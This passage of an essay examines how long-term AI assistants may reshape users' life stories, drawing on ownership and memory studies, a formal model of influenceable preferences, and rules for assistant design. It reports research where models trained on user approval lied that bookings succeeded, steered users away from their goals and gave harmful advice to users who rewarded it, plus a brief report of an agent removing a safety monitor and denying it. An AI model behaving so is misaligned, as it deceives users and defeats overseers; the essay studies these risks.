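Both would need to interpret regret carefully, because someone may regret a message that was out of character or one that was in character but led their partner to leave. "It wasn't me" is better evidence that a message was out of character than "I regretted it instantly", though people also say "it wasn't me" to avoid blame.

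The approaches differ on conversations in which Claude says nothing false and the user's values don't change. Suppose Claude tells the woman that she put music on hold to raise her son. This fits the facts and her values, so there would probably be little wrong with it by the study's measures. But on the narrative view, Claude has chosen between the two readings of her band years for her. The study did look for distorted beliefs about a user's own identity, but this reading could influence her without being distorted.

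The narrative view would sometimes be more lenient. A man who has meant for years to apologise to his brother might have Claude write the whole letter. Claude Opus 4.5 could well flag this as action distortion, since the most common form of action distortion was complete scripts for personal matters. If he recognises every sentence as what he has wanted to say, the letter belongs to his story even though Claude wrote it. Sharma and colleagues could agree that nobody was actually disempowered, so the narrative view conflicts here with the rating, not with their definition.

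Their definition works less well for people whose values change. They think people must discover their values for themselves, but a conversation may help someone form new ones. If the young Russian had abandoned socialism after arguing with Claude about land reform, his new judgments would conflict with his old values but fit his new ones. As in Parfit's version, only an account of how he changed could show whether the change was distortion or growth.

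One clear advantage of values is that people without life stories have them too. Strawson could judge whether a message expressed his current values without fitting it into a narrative, so the study's measure is better for someone like him.

### What one conversation leaves out

The researchers examined each conversation separately, partly for privacy, so they couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. A self-narrative can change through many small steps that would each look harmless in a single transcript. An assistant might refer to the woman's band as a "hobby" forty times in three years, while she asks about insurance, childcare and a broken amplifier. By the fourth year she might use the word herself, without any sense of having been persuaded.

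Sharma and colleagues recognise that small distortions can add up. They compare this to the way people can "lose themselves" in a relationship for decades and realise it only later. Their method detects actual harm only if the user has such a realisation and mentions it in the same conversation, so it misses users who never have one.

Some evidence suggests that people notice slow changes in themselves. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), users of AI companions described a gradual shift in how they saw themselves. One had become more confident, but couldn't say whether this came from the constant praise or from working through personal problems. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' use of companion chatbots, describes a user whose offline personality seemed to be moving towards the persona they played in the app. Another had begun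 to resemble their characters more than they liked. These reports show that such changes can happen, but not how often, and they come only from people who noticed.

### Whether the words feel like one's own

People feel less ownership of text that an AI helped them write, so a user's sense of ownership may be one sign of an assistant's influence. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) asked 176 people to write an email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. On a 7-point scale, they rated their ownership of the proposal about 1.0 point lower than that of the email, and their ownership of the cover letter 0.85 lower. Writing with AI also took less effort. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since people may care less about a proposal than an email even when they write both alone.

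For half the participants, the software imitated their writing style, using a sample of their earlier work. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though they also accepted more of the AI's text. An assistant with ten years of someone's messages could probably imitate that person's style much better, so the feeling of ownership would be least reliable when the assistant knows its user best.

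Writers can also consider a text theirs without hearing their own voice in it. One participant in *TombWriter* (2026), a study of fiction written with AI, said that a story was "technically mine" but that his voice was lost, because the characters didn't behave as they did in his head. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people felt little ownership of postcard messages written entirely by AI, but still didn't name the AI as the author.

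An assistant can help people write without supplying the words. In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026), 401 people wrote about what they were grateful for. Some received questions when they paused for 20 seconds. Others received suggested text after about one second, such as thanks for always being there in a letter to "Baba". People who received questions credited themselves with a larger share of the text, but the two groups didn't reliably differ in how much they felt the text was theirs. Those who received suggested text found the software easier to use, and their positive feelings increased more. Among them, people who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership and control. Everyone had some AI help, so the study can't show how either group would have felt after writing alone.

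These ratings came soon after the writing. The problem gets worse when people have to rely on memory, as Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found with 184 people in *The AI Memory Gap*. Participants listed ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot, and a week later said which parts had been their own.

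| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% |

People who had put a chatbot's idea into their own words usually remembered the idea as theirs, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those ideas were about plastic waste, and people may remember better who first told them something more personal, such as that they had sacrificed music for a child. But they also have much more time to forget over ten years than over a week. If the woman retells the assistant's interpretation in her own words, she may later sincerely say that she thought of it herself.

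This isn't always a loss, because people learn from others in the same way. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people who asked AI how to handle difficult conversations but mostly wrote their own messages. Participants felt they had become more empathetic and better at communicating, and some seemed to need the AI less as they absorbed its lessons. Others doubted themselves or worried about losing what made them distinctive. Forgetting where an idea came from, or feeling that it is theirs, therefore doesn't settle whether someone has made it their own. A better test is whether they can explain it, apply it to a new case and reject it when it doesn't fit.

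### Telling the same life every year

Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and proposes interviewing people after they receive guidance. Interviews a few weeks later could show whether someone sent a message and regretted it. To find out what happens to people's self-narratives, researchers would need to record their life stories before they start using an assistant and again over several years.

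Psychologists already have a suitable procedure, in which people tell their life story around seven important memories, as the students in Turkey and Germany did. Participants in *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span* did this up to five times from 2003 onwards. They had a new interviewer each time, so that they would tell the whole story again instead of updating the last version. *Lifespan effects of current age*, from the same project, used 698 stories from 172 people.

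A study could randomly assign new users to one of two assistants. One would ask questions before interpreting anything, and the other would offer interpretations freely. A third group would use no assistant, to show how much life stories change without one. Everyone would tell their life story at the start and then once a year, to interviewers who didn't know which group they were in. With the users' permission, researchers would also keep dated copies of their conversations with the assistants.

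They could then look for interpretations that appeared first in the assistant's replies and later in the person's own story. They would ask the person where each interpretation came from and which particular memory supports it. Friends who had never seen the conversations could describe the same events. A new study should also have some participants tell their lives twice within two weeks, as the earlier project did in 2003. The differences between the two versions would show how much a story varies when almost nothing has happened, so researchers wouldn't attribute ordinary variation to the assistant.

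Participants would listen to their first recording only at the end, because hearing an old version could change the next one. They would then say whether they had grown or lost something. The study would be expensive, many people would drop out, and companies would replace the models several times before it ended. It would also have to include people like Strawson, who might produce a life story only because an interviewer had asked for one. Researchers could record each year what these people care about, and check whether the assistant had given them a story they never wanted.

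## An assistant that changes the story it is judged by

Suppose researchers ran that study for ten years and found that people's life stories had drifted towards their assistants' interpretations. Some of the drift might be harmless, since friends and spouses change one another's stories too. The drift would be a bigger problem if developers had also used those stories to judge how well the assistants worked.

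A designer who accepts the narrative view will want to do that, and the trouble follows in five steps:

1. The designer scores the assistant by how well its actions fit the principal's self-narrative.
2. The assistant's questions, summaries and suggested wording influence that self-narrative.
3. The assistant can therefore raise its score either by fitting its actions to the story or by changing the story to fit its actions.
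4. Training that rewards a high score strengthens whichever method raises the score more easily, and sometimes that will be changing the story.
5. A high score then no longer shows that the assistant is serving the person.

The result is capture, in which the assistant influences a person's self-narrative so that serving the story no longer serves the person independently of that influence. Suppose the woman's assistant is good at college applications and bad at finding a recording studio. It will score better if she comes to see music as something she has outgrown. If it calls music her "old hobby" often enough, she may sincerely tell that story, and the assistant will then fit it very well.

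The rewritten accounts and forgotten sources of ideas already support the second step. The fourth step, that ordinary training can lead an assistant to change the story, needs more evidence.

### What training on approval can produce

Capture doesn't require a plan. If answers that flatter someone's past score well in training, the model will produce more of them, whether or not it aims to change that person's story.

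In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues further trained a small, safety-trained model on the approval of simulated users. In one setup, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, for instance by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in that weather. Users who no longer want a ticket won't complain about not having one, so the model could avoid disapproval by changing what they wanted.

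In simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to use cues about users' character to identify the 2 per cent who rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, and it did so only with them, treating the others properly. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The reasoning quite often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users for their supposed benefit, though openly harmful motives were rare. Written reasoning may not show what produced an answer, but the researchers had rewarded only approval, not manipulation.

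*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model can't tell which users want flattery. In the training program it used, about a quarter of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The study varied this share from none to half, then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts whose authors ask whether they are in the wrong. Other Reddit users had already judged half of these authors to be at fault. For every 10 percentage points added to the share of validation-seekers in training, the model became 3 to 4 points more likely to clear people at fault. It still distinguished them from the innocent as well as before, but it was more willing to clear everyone. Explicitly asking to hear if they were wrong gave people little protection. The model's rate of clearing those at fault rose by 11 points when they made this request,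 compared with 13 when they didn't.

When the researchers instead told the model during training what each user wanted, it mostly flattered those who wanted flattery, much as in the earlier experiment. An assistant with ten years of memories has plenty of clues about what its principal likes to hear, so it could learn to target her in the same way.

Both experiments used small models and simulated users. Conversations in the 2024 experiment lasted one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable. Nobody has shown that training can teach an assistant to rewrite a life story over several years, but it wouldn't need to learn such a long-term strategy if each agreeable answer changed the story slightly. Agreement doesn't always win approval, either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that whether agreement increases trust depends on the task and on how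 the system expresses it. Still, the problem has reached real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering.

### A model of people whom an AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each step a value. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states that the person can be in, each written θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions,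 and each one has its own reward function. The AI's action can change the person as well as the world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′, starting from s and θ. A self-narrative can be part of θ, since it affects how someone evaluates what happens to them.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and values the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's values at that step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him.

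The designer has to decide which of Bob's reward functions should count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers. Several refer to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Favors making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what earlier selves thought of the change |
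| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had under inaction | Gives up on improving on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Can still favor influence, such as clickbait |
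| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may rate the policy below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

They concluded that every objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. In 2024, they thought that recommender systems that maximise clicks came closest to real-time reward, and that the standard method of training language models on human comparisons came closest to final reward. People compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have influenced their judgment.

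The natural shifts objective is based on what the woman would have come to think without the assistant. This may make it seem the best fit for a life story, but it also makes the objective hard to apply, because after ten years with an assistant, nobody can say what story she would have told without one. A randomised study could estimate the average effect on a group, but not the effect on her.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that retelling an example can make the influence look welcome without changing the mathematics. Suppose the AI played Bob a kind of music he couldn't stand until he loved it. The numbers could be the same as in the original example, yet few people would object. The model can represent that Bob changed, but its formal structure need not distinguish between his being corrupted and his acquiring a taste.

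### One year, three policies

To apply this to a life story, suppose the woman starts the year believing that she let her band down when she left. Her assistant could follow one of three policies. It could help with her nursing applications and leave her story alone. It could flatter her by saying the others were jealous and held her back, until she believes it. Or it could honestly challenge her account and encourage her to ring the drummer, who tells her that the others were planning to split up anyway. The table gives invented scores for each policy, judged by the story she held at the start and by the one she holds at the end.

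| Policy | Score by her first story | Score by her final story |
|---|---|---|
| Practical help | 6 | 6 |
| Flattery | 2 | 9 |
| Honest challenge | 3 | 8 |

Her first story corresponds to initial reward in Carroll's model. By that standard, practical help, which leaves her story alone, scores much higher than flattery or honest challenge, which both change it. The woman who began the year would have found the praise false and the questions intrusive. Her first story ranks honest challenge one point above flattery, but an assistant that followed it would still choose practical help. Her final story corresponds to final reward, and by that standard flattery scores highest.

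No weighted average of the two scores makes honest challenge the best policy. If the first story has weight w and the final story 1 − w, practical help scores 6, flattery 9 − 7w and honest challenge 8 − 5w. Honest challenge beats flattery only if w is more than 1/2, and beats practical help only if w is less than 2/5. Other numbers could make it win, but this example shows that a designer can know exactly what the woman thought before and after, and still have no reason to prefer the policy that told her the truth.

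Optimizing for initial reward doesn't always prevent change, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there however unhappy he became, changing him into someone who hates what it is doing for him.

Schechtman's reality constraint helps if the facts contradict the flattering story. But the woman can't easily check whether her bandmates were jealous fifteen years ago, and a flattering assistant would succeed most with claims like that. So we also have to consider how her story changed. In the honest case, she asked someone who had been there and could have given her an unwelcome answer, while in the flattering case she heard the same message until she accepted it.

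The narrative view can accommodate this distinction, because it already separates the Russian who revised his ideals from the one who got used to money. But the flattered woman can also explain her change, perhaps in words the assistant supplied, so finding out what happened requires evidence that the assistant didn't shape.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat alignment as governing an AI's influence on people's preferences over time. They want those preferences to develop coherently, with people's endorsement on reflection, a good grounding in knowledge and protection from manipulation, and in a way that leaves people with more power to act. The flattered woman's story could be coherent, and she might endorse it after much reflection. The framework would then have to rely mostly on the conditions about knowledge and manipulation to find fault with her story, and those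 are the hardest for an assistant to check from what she says.

Her choices alone wouldn't show whether her moral views had changed. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Over sessions spanning up to two weeks, people changed their answers to identical cases between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the case was hard. Some seemed to be simplifying how they decided, while others varied for no clear reason. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow real changes of moral view and ignore the effects of tiredness or inattention, but that choices don't reveal which of these caused a different answer. An assistant that treated every changed answer as growth could add a new chapter to someone's life story when she was only tired or distracted.

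### Keeping someone connected

Connectedness-weighting has the same problem, even though it doesn't require a story. An assistant can raise connectedness by repeating the person's old plans, arranging their week around old habits and never mentioning anything new.

Suppose the assistant adds the value the woman places on its work now to the value her later self will place on it, after multiplying the later value by the connectedness between the two selves. If the assistant keeps her much as she is, both selves value the result at 6 and their connectedness is 0.9, so the total is 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4. If it helps her become a nurse, both selves value the result at 7, but nursing changes her so much that connectedness falls to 0.5, and the total is 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.5. Under this rule, the assistant should keep her from changing, although both selves would value the result more if she changed.

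Pettigrew's formula avoids this result because it takes a weighted average, so nursing scores 7 and staying the same scores 6. But the assistant can still influence the average when the selves disagree, as they do over flattery. Suppose the assistant measures from the self who exists at the end of the year, as Pettigrew's rule would by then require. If flattery leaves her connectedness to her old self at 0.5, it scores (9 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5, or about 6.7, which beats the 6 for practical help. If connectedness falls to 0.2, flattery scores about 7.8, so the assistant does better the more it weakens her connection to the self who would have objected.

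If the assistant instead measures from the woman's self at the start of the year, that self always has at least half the weight, and practical help always scores highest. Weighting therefore has the same fault as the story, because the assistant can change what the designer judges it by. Depending on the formula and the reference self, the assistant scores best by keeping the woman from changing or by separating her from her past.

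### Anchoring to old preferences

An assistant might hold people to their past without any such incentive. In the simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, the assistant slowly updates its picture of the user's values, and its conversation pulls the user back towards that picture. The strength of the pull is α and the speed of updating is λ. The user also learns from their surroundings at a rate w, while the surroundings change at a steady speed v. In the long run, the user's values lag behind their surroundings by

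(α + λ)v / (λw)

At the simulation's default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), the assistant's pull doubles the lag from 20 steps of change to 40.

The user would find this hard to notice. The gap between their values and the assistant's picture of them settles at v/λ, however strong the pull is. In the model, people decide how much to rely on the assistant from this gap alone, so someone whom the assistant holds far back relies on it as much as someone it barely affects. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden, extreme change in the surroundings, users with a weak pull (0.1) recovered quickly, while those with a strong pull (0.5) remained badly adapted and kept using the assistant heavily.

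These results depend on the assumptions that assistants pull people towards their past values and that adapting to one's surroundings is good. The young Russian would have rejected the second assumption, because he wanted his wife to stop him from adapting to life on a great estate. The calculation shows how anchoring could go unnoticed, but not that it happens to real users.

There is better evidence that assistants' pictures of people go out of date. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on six-month histories of conversations with simulated users. In one example, a user likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct frameworks. Users don't state their new preference in the conversation where they mention such an event. The best model chose the right reply out of five 52.8 per cent of the time.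 When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the old preference 29 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 25 per cent expected if they had chosen evenly among the four wrong replies. The difference is modest, but it appeared in all 25 models. On a set of 200 questions, adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra by 22 percentage points and Gemini 4 Argon by 11.

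People don't always know that they have changed, so an assistant can't rely on them to supply that sentence. But guessing is risky too. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked about preferences related to events they were planning. Between two and five of six related preferences moved by three or more points on a seven-point scale after only 17.5 per cent of the events. The benchmark rewards a model for inferring what a new chief executive or a new parent probably wants. An assistant that was very good at this might conclude, when the woman's son was born, that she had given up music, and so replace her old story with a conventional new one.

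### The reply that every story has co-authors

A defender of such assistants can answer that nobody writes their life story alone. MacIntyre thought people were at most co-authors of their own stories, and a mother or an old friend may influence someone's story more than any software does. The defender may say that if an assistant's influence counts as capture, so does the influence of every close friend.

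This is a good reply to the claim that influence is wrong in itself. The woman's story changes after she talks to the drummer, and she is better off for it. But the capture argument is about judging someone by a story they helped write. Friends usually aren't judged this way, and a friend's success in talking someone into a new view of their past isn't good evidence that the view is right. Assistants also differ from friends in their scale, persistence and the interests of the companies that provide them.

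One company's training decisions can affect millions of stories at once. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the others read a fixed text that combined considerations from the three models. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending a decision or advocating any values. Afterwards, people who had talked to a model gave more priority than the readers did to personal interests, such as their own success, and less to values that concern relations with others. The shift was moderate, at 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and all three models moved people in nearly the same direction. People's opinions of the models didn't predict who would shift.

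The effect had almost disappeared by the next task, and people's values and advice did not become detectably more alike. These results don't show that chatbots are making everyone selfish. But friends often influence a person in different directions, so one can correct another. If three competing assistants all lean the same way, asking a second one may not be much of a check. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* describes another effect of scale that a friend doesn't have, in which some users' wish for reassurance changes what a model tells everyone else.

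Persistence is more a matter of degree. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) expect people to feel more of a relationship with an AI when it remembers them and does more for them. The two then depend on each other's behaviour, share a history and become harder to replace. Kirk and colleagues argue that people's preferences and identities develop partly within such a relationship, so designers can't treat them as fixed targets outside it. A mother may have as long a history with her daughter and as much influence, but she isn't present for every email, budget and sleepless night, and she doesn't usually write the summary of her daughter's life that other people consult. If the woman's assistant also drafts her diary entries and her messages to old friends, much of the evidence she might check her story against will contain the assistant's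 wording.

The provider's interests are harder to dismiss. Williams and colleagues write that companies might train on their users' approval because the feedback is free and helps to personalise answers, and because satisfied people use the product more. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for well-being, adds that usage-based pricing and customer retention goals favour immediate satisfaction, while companies rarely measure how people fare over longer periods. But flattery can also embarrass companies and lose them customers, and Anthropic has trained newer models to flatter less.

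Friends and relatives also have interests that can affect what they say about someone's past. A woman who knows about her parents' divorce can allow for it when her mother describes her father, but she can't easily discover that an assistant's answer about her twenties was reassuring because reassuring answers scored well in training. The company may not know either, if it measures only how satisfied she is with the story she now tells.

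## Four rules for an assistant, tried on the cases

A designer who refuses to judge an assistant by a story it can influence still has to decide what it should do when its principal's wishes conflict. The cases so far suggest four possible rules:

- The instruction rule: do what the person asks for now.
- The weighting rule: add up the wishes of the person's past, present and future selves, weighting each by its connectedness to a chosen self.
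- The story rule: do what best fits the person's self-narrative.
- The authorship rule: protect the person's ability to author and revise a story, without adopting any version of it as the goal.

A principal can easily check whether her assistant follows the instruction rule, because she knows what she asked for and can see what it did. Under the weighting or story rule, the assistant relies on something she may never see, such as a number or an interpretation of her past, and could use it to override her. Dresser defends something like the instruction rule for patients, because she thinks a decision made today can help only the patient who exists today. Strawson, who cares about how he is now, would probably accept the instruction rule too. The rule works badly when people are tempted, as with the user who wants thirty minutes on social media at 1:05.

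The weighting rule protects selves who aren't there to object when the decision is made, such as the woodwork teacher at fifty-five or the woman who skipped holidays in her twenties. Pettigrew defends the rule for people making their own choices, and McMahan reasons similarly about patients with dementia.

Supporters of the story rule can point to the two older Russians, since only an account of how each man changed distinguishes them. Schechtman's 1996 theory explains why that account matters, though she offers it as a theory of persons, not as advice for assistants. Dworkin comes closest to applying the rule. He would have doctors follow Margo's directive because of how she wanted her whole life to go.

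The authorship rule is a response to capture. If no version of the story is the goal, the assistant gains nothing by moving its principal from one version to another. But the rule doesn't directly determine what an assistant should do with the woman's savings, so it needs a procedure, and the obvious one is a conversation. The assistant shows her what she said in earlier years, adds any relevant facts, asks what she thinks now, and does what she decides. If she can't answer, it keeps as many options open as possible.

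On the day of a decision, the authorship rule is usually the instruction rule with a conversation added. The two differ more on ordinary days, because the authorship rule also requires the assistant to keep dated copies of what she says, avoid supplying interpretations she hasn't asked for, and give her the same answer whatever she hopes to hear. The authorship rule can also be gamed. If a developer measured authorship by how often people revised their stories, an assistant could score well by unsettling those people.

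### Two proposals close to the authorship rule

Kirk and colleagues argue for "socioaffective alignment", which concerns how an AI behaves within "the social and psychological ecosystem co-created with its user". They are interested in conflicts within one person, rather than the conflicts between people that other researchers study, such as whose values a model should reflect. One person may want comfort now and a better life later, or an AI's company as well as close friends. They quote a blogger who chatted with an AI for hours without breaks and fell in love with it without wanting or expecting to.

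Nothing went wrong under the instruction rule, since each message was a new request to continue. Kirk and colleagues would ask whether the AI was supporting the blogger's basic psychological needs or exploiting them. Needs are a better standard than a life story in one respect, because a flattering conversation can change what people say about themselves more easily than what they need. But somebody has to decide what people need, and a man who is content with two friends may not want an assistant that keeps urging him to meet more people.

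Kanwal and Tran propose constructive alignment, which sets conditions for how an AI may influence people's preferences. They divide those preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. For the woman, these might be taking an evening off, finishing a record, being a musician and looking after her family. The story rule mainly serves her identity, while the instruction rule serves whichever layer produced her latest request.

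Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a control problem in which an AI's actions and interface design change the person as well as the world. They limit how a person's values may change but set no target for those values, which makes their proposal similar to the authorship rule. Some of their language should still worry that rule's supporters. Kanwal and Tran want changes in values to be coherent, which may not matter to someone like Strawson, and they describe the task as "governing long-term value formation". An assistant that governed someone's values, even to protect their freedom, would have more power over them than one that took orders.

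The research they review also complicates asking, the authorship rule's main tool. People often form a preference only when someone asks for it. They like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, although the numbers mean the same thing. After choosing, they tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when they were unsure to begin with. The woman is unsure about music, so "When did you give up the band?" and "When will you get back to the band?" could each push her towards one reading of those years. "What happened with the band?" is better, though no wording is perfectly neutral. The assistant could ask in different ways at different times and see whether her answer stays the same.

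### The six cases

The table gives the most natural result of each rule. For Chail, it covers only how the assistant should respond to his belief that he is an assassin, since any assistant should refuse to help with an attack.

| Case | Instruction rule | Weighting rule | Story rule | Authorship rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Russian asks for his land back | Revoke the gift | Revoke or refuse, depending on the reference self | Revoke if he revised his ideals, refuse if comfort corrupted him | Put the young man's reasons to him, then do as he decides |
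| A patient with dementia and a directive has pneumonia | No usable instruction | Treat or don't, depending on the reference self | Follow the directive | No answer about treatment |
| The Episodic teacher asks about a headship | Go by what he wants now | Headship by his records, teaching by his feelings | No story to serve | Go by what he wants now, and offer a story only if he asks |
| The woman orders the training, and her memory record implies that she gave up music | Pay | Pay | Pay | Ask what the record leaves out, then do as she decides |
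| Chail says he is an assassin | Play along if he asks | Support a purpose he has held for months | Reject the parts that are false | Question it, and give the same answer every day |
| A user wants a scripted message to a partner | Write it | Write it unless likely regret outweighs the wish | Write it if it fits the user's own account of the relationship | Ask what the user wants to say, then help to word it |

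The Russian will probably still want his land after hearing the young man's reasons, so the assistant will usually do the same thing under the instruction and authorship rules. Under the story rule, it could refuse him, but only if it were confident that comfort had changed him. By refusing, it would be keeping land from a competent man because of its own reading of his character.

The authorship rule has its own difficulty here, because the young man was trying to author his life when he signed the document. If people can always undo what they signed earlier, nobody can make a lasting commitment. The assistant could make the older man wait three months and ask again, which would stop a whim. But the young man feared a slow change, which would outlast the delay. When the person asking is calm and well informed, the authorship rule therefore favors letting him revise his story over holding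 him to it. Anyone who thinks this is unfair to the young man has a reason to prefer the story rule.

For the patient with dementia, the story rule gives the clearest answer, because the directive belongs to the last version of her story that she could author. The instruction rule gives no answer unless the assistant counts reaching for a hand as an instruction, and the authorship rule can't protect an ability that the disease has destroyed. Following directives arguably protects authorship in general, since healthy people can plan for dementia only if others will carry out the plan. That is a good reason to take directives seriously, but it doesn't show that they should outweigh something the patient still values, which is Jaworska's concern. The authorship rule is more useful years earlier, while the patient can still revise her directive.

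The story rule does badly in the teacher's case because there is no story for it to serve. The weighting rule's result depends on which kind of connection the assistant counts. The other two rules agree unless the teacher asks for a longer view of his career, as Conrad might have. An assistant following the authorship rule would then help him work one out.

The weighting and story rules both fail with the memory record because they rely on stored entries, which omit her Sundays playing music with a friend. The omission makes her connection to her second-year self look weaker and the story of a woman who gave up music look complete. The instruction rule avoids the bad record by ignoring it, but then the assistant can't remind her that she saved for eight years. The authorship rule does better because the assistant asks, though a woman who wanted to pay a bill may resent questions about her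 twenties. The assistant should save such questions for large or irreversible steps that conflict with something she said before. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has a comparable example. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an agent that pays bills automatically should ask first if the bank details have changed.

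Chail's case shows that none of the rules is enough alone, because each only determines whose wishes to serve, and none forbids serving a wish to kill. Developers have to add that prohibition separately. The rules still give different results for his beliefs. The weighting rule does worst, because by December he had held his plan for most of a year and his recent selves supported it. The story rule excludes the Sith lord, who fails the reality constraint, but not the wish to avenge a real massacre. Under the authorship rule, the assistant would also question the wish for revenge and whether his life had to end in death. Chail could still revise his story, and he did so in the castle grounds.

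The scripted messages are the only case where the weighting rule has a clear advantage. Suppose sending a message is worth 5 to a man tonight, but having sent it will be worth −8 to him tomorrow. He'll hardly change overnight, so the connectedness between the two selves might be 0.95. Sending then scores 5 − 0.95 × 8 = −2.6, so the assistant should hold back. Under the instruction rule, the assistant wouldn't take the regret into account. But the weighting rule requires the assistant to predict that regret, and it may be wrong about a man who has finally found the courage to write. Under the authorship rule, it could mention the risk and ask him what he wants to say, which would also give him a message that sounded like him.

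In all six cases, what the person says at one moment doesn't settle what to do, and someone else holds a record or a power that could. The cases differ in whether the person can still answer questions, whether anyone can undo the decision, who else would suffer from it, and where the wish came from. Sarai encouraged Chail, and Claude wrote messages that its users later disowned, whereas the Russian's wife didn't make him want his land back and Margo's doctors didn't write her directive. The story rule is more convincing in the older, philosophical cases partly because whoever applies it had little to do with producing the story.

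### Records of who wrote what

Under either the story rule or the authorship rule, an assistant needs a way to distinguish its principal's contributions to the life story from its own. It could label every entry in its memory with a date and an author.

| Year | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "I want to make a record" | The woman |
| 6 | She put music on hold to raise her son | The assistant, in an email it drafted for her |
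| 7 | "I put music on hold" | The woman, a year after the assistant's draft |
| 10 | She has finished with music | The assistant, inferring from a sold amplifier |

People need such labels because, as the week-long memory experiment showed, they often mistake a chatbot's idea for their own once they have reworded it. KIberblick reports that OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec includes part of this distinction. Under the spec, a model should separate what the user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so.

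Ordinary software outside the model should record which words the model produced, so that the log doesn't depend on the model alone. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI said one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Labels can't show whether the woman has made "on hold" her own or just picked it up, but the assistant can use them to choose which phrase to ask her about. Reading a long record of oneself can also be unpleasant. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, notes that fitness and mood trackers were supposed to reveal people's "true self" but often made them anxious and self-critical. The assistant should therefore keep the labels available but not show them constantly.

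### Correction, deletion and moving elsewhere

The woman should be able to change the entry for the tenth year if it is wrong. A correction works best as a new dated entry beside the old one, because overwriting the old entry would hide that the assistant had been wrong and may have advised her on that basis. Deletion should remove the entry completely, which ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" setting doesn't do. KIberblick reports that the Model Spec forbids a model to claim it has saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has.

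Deletion protects people who have good reason to want a record gone, such as someone whose former partner might read it. It can also destroy evidence a person would need later. If the older Russian deleted the young man's letters, the assistant could no longer put the young man's reasons to him. Before deleting them, the assistant could warn him once that he may want the letters later, and then do as he asks. Refusing would preserve the letters in case he changes his mind, but it would deny him control over his own papers.

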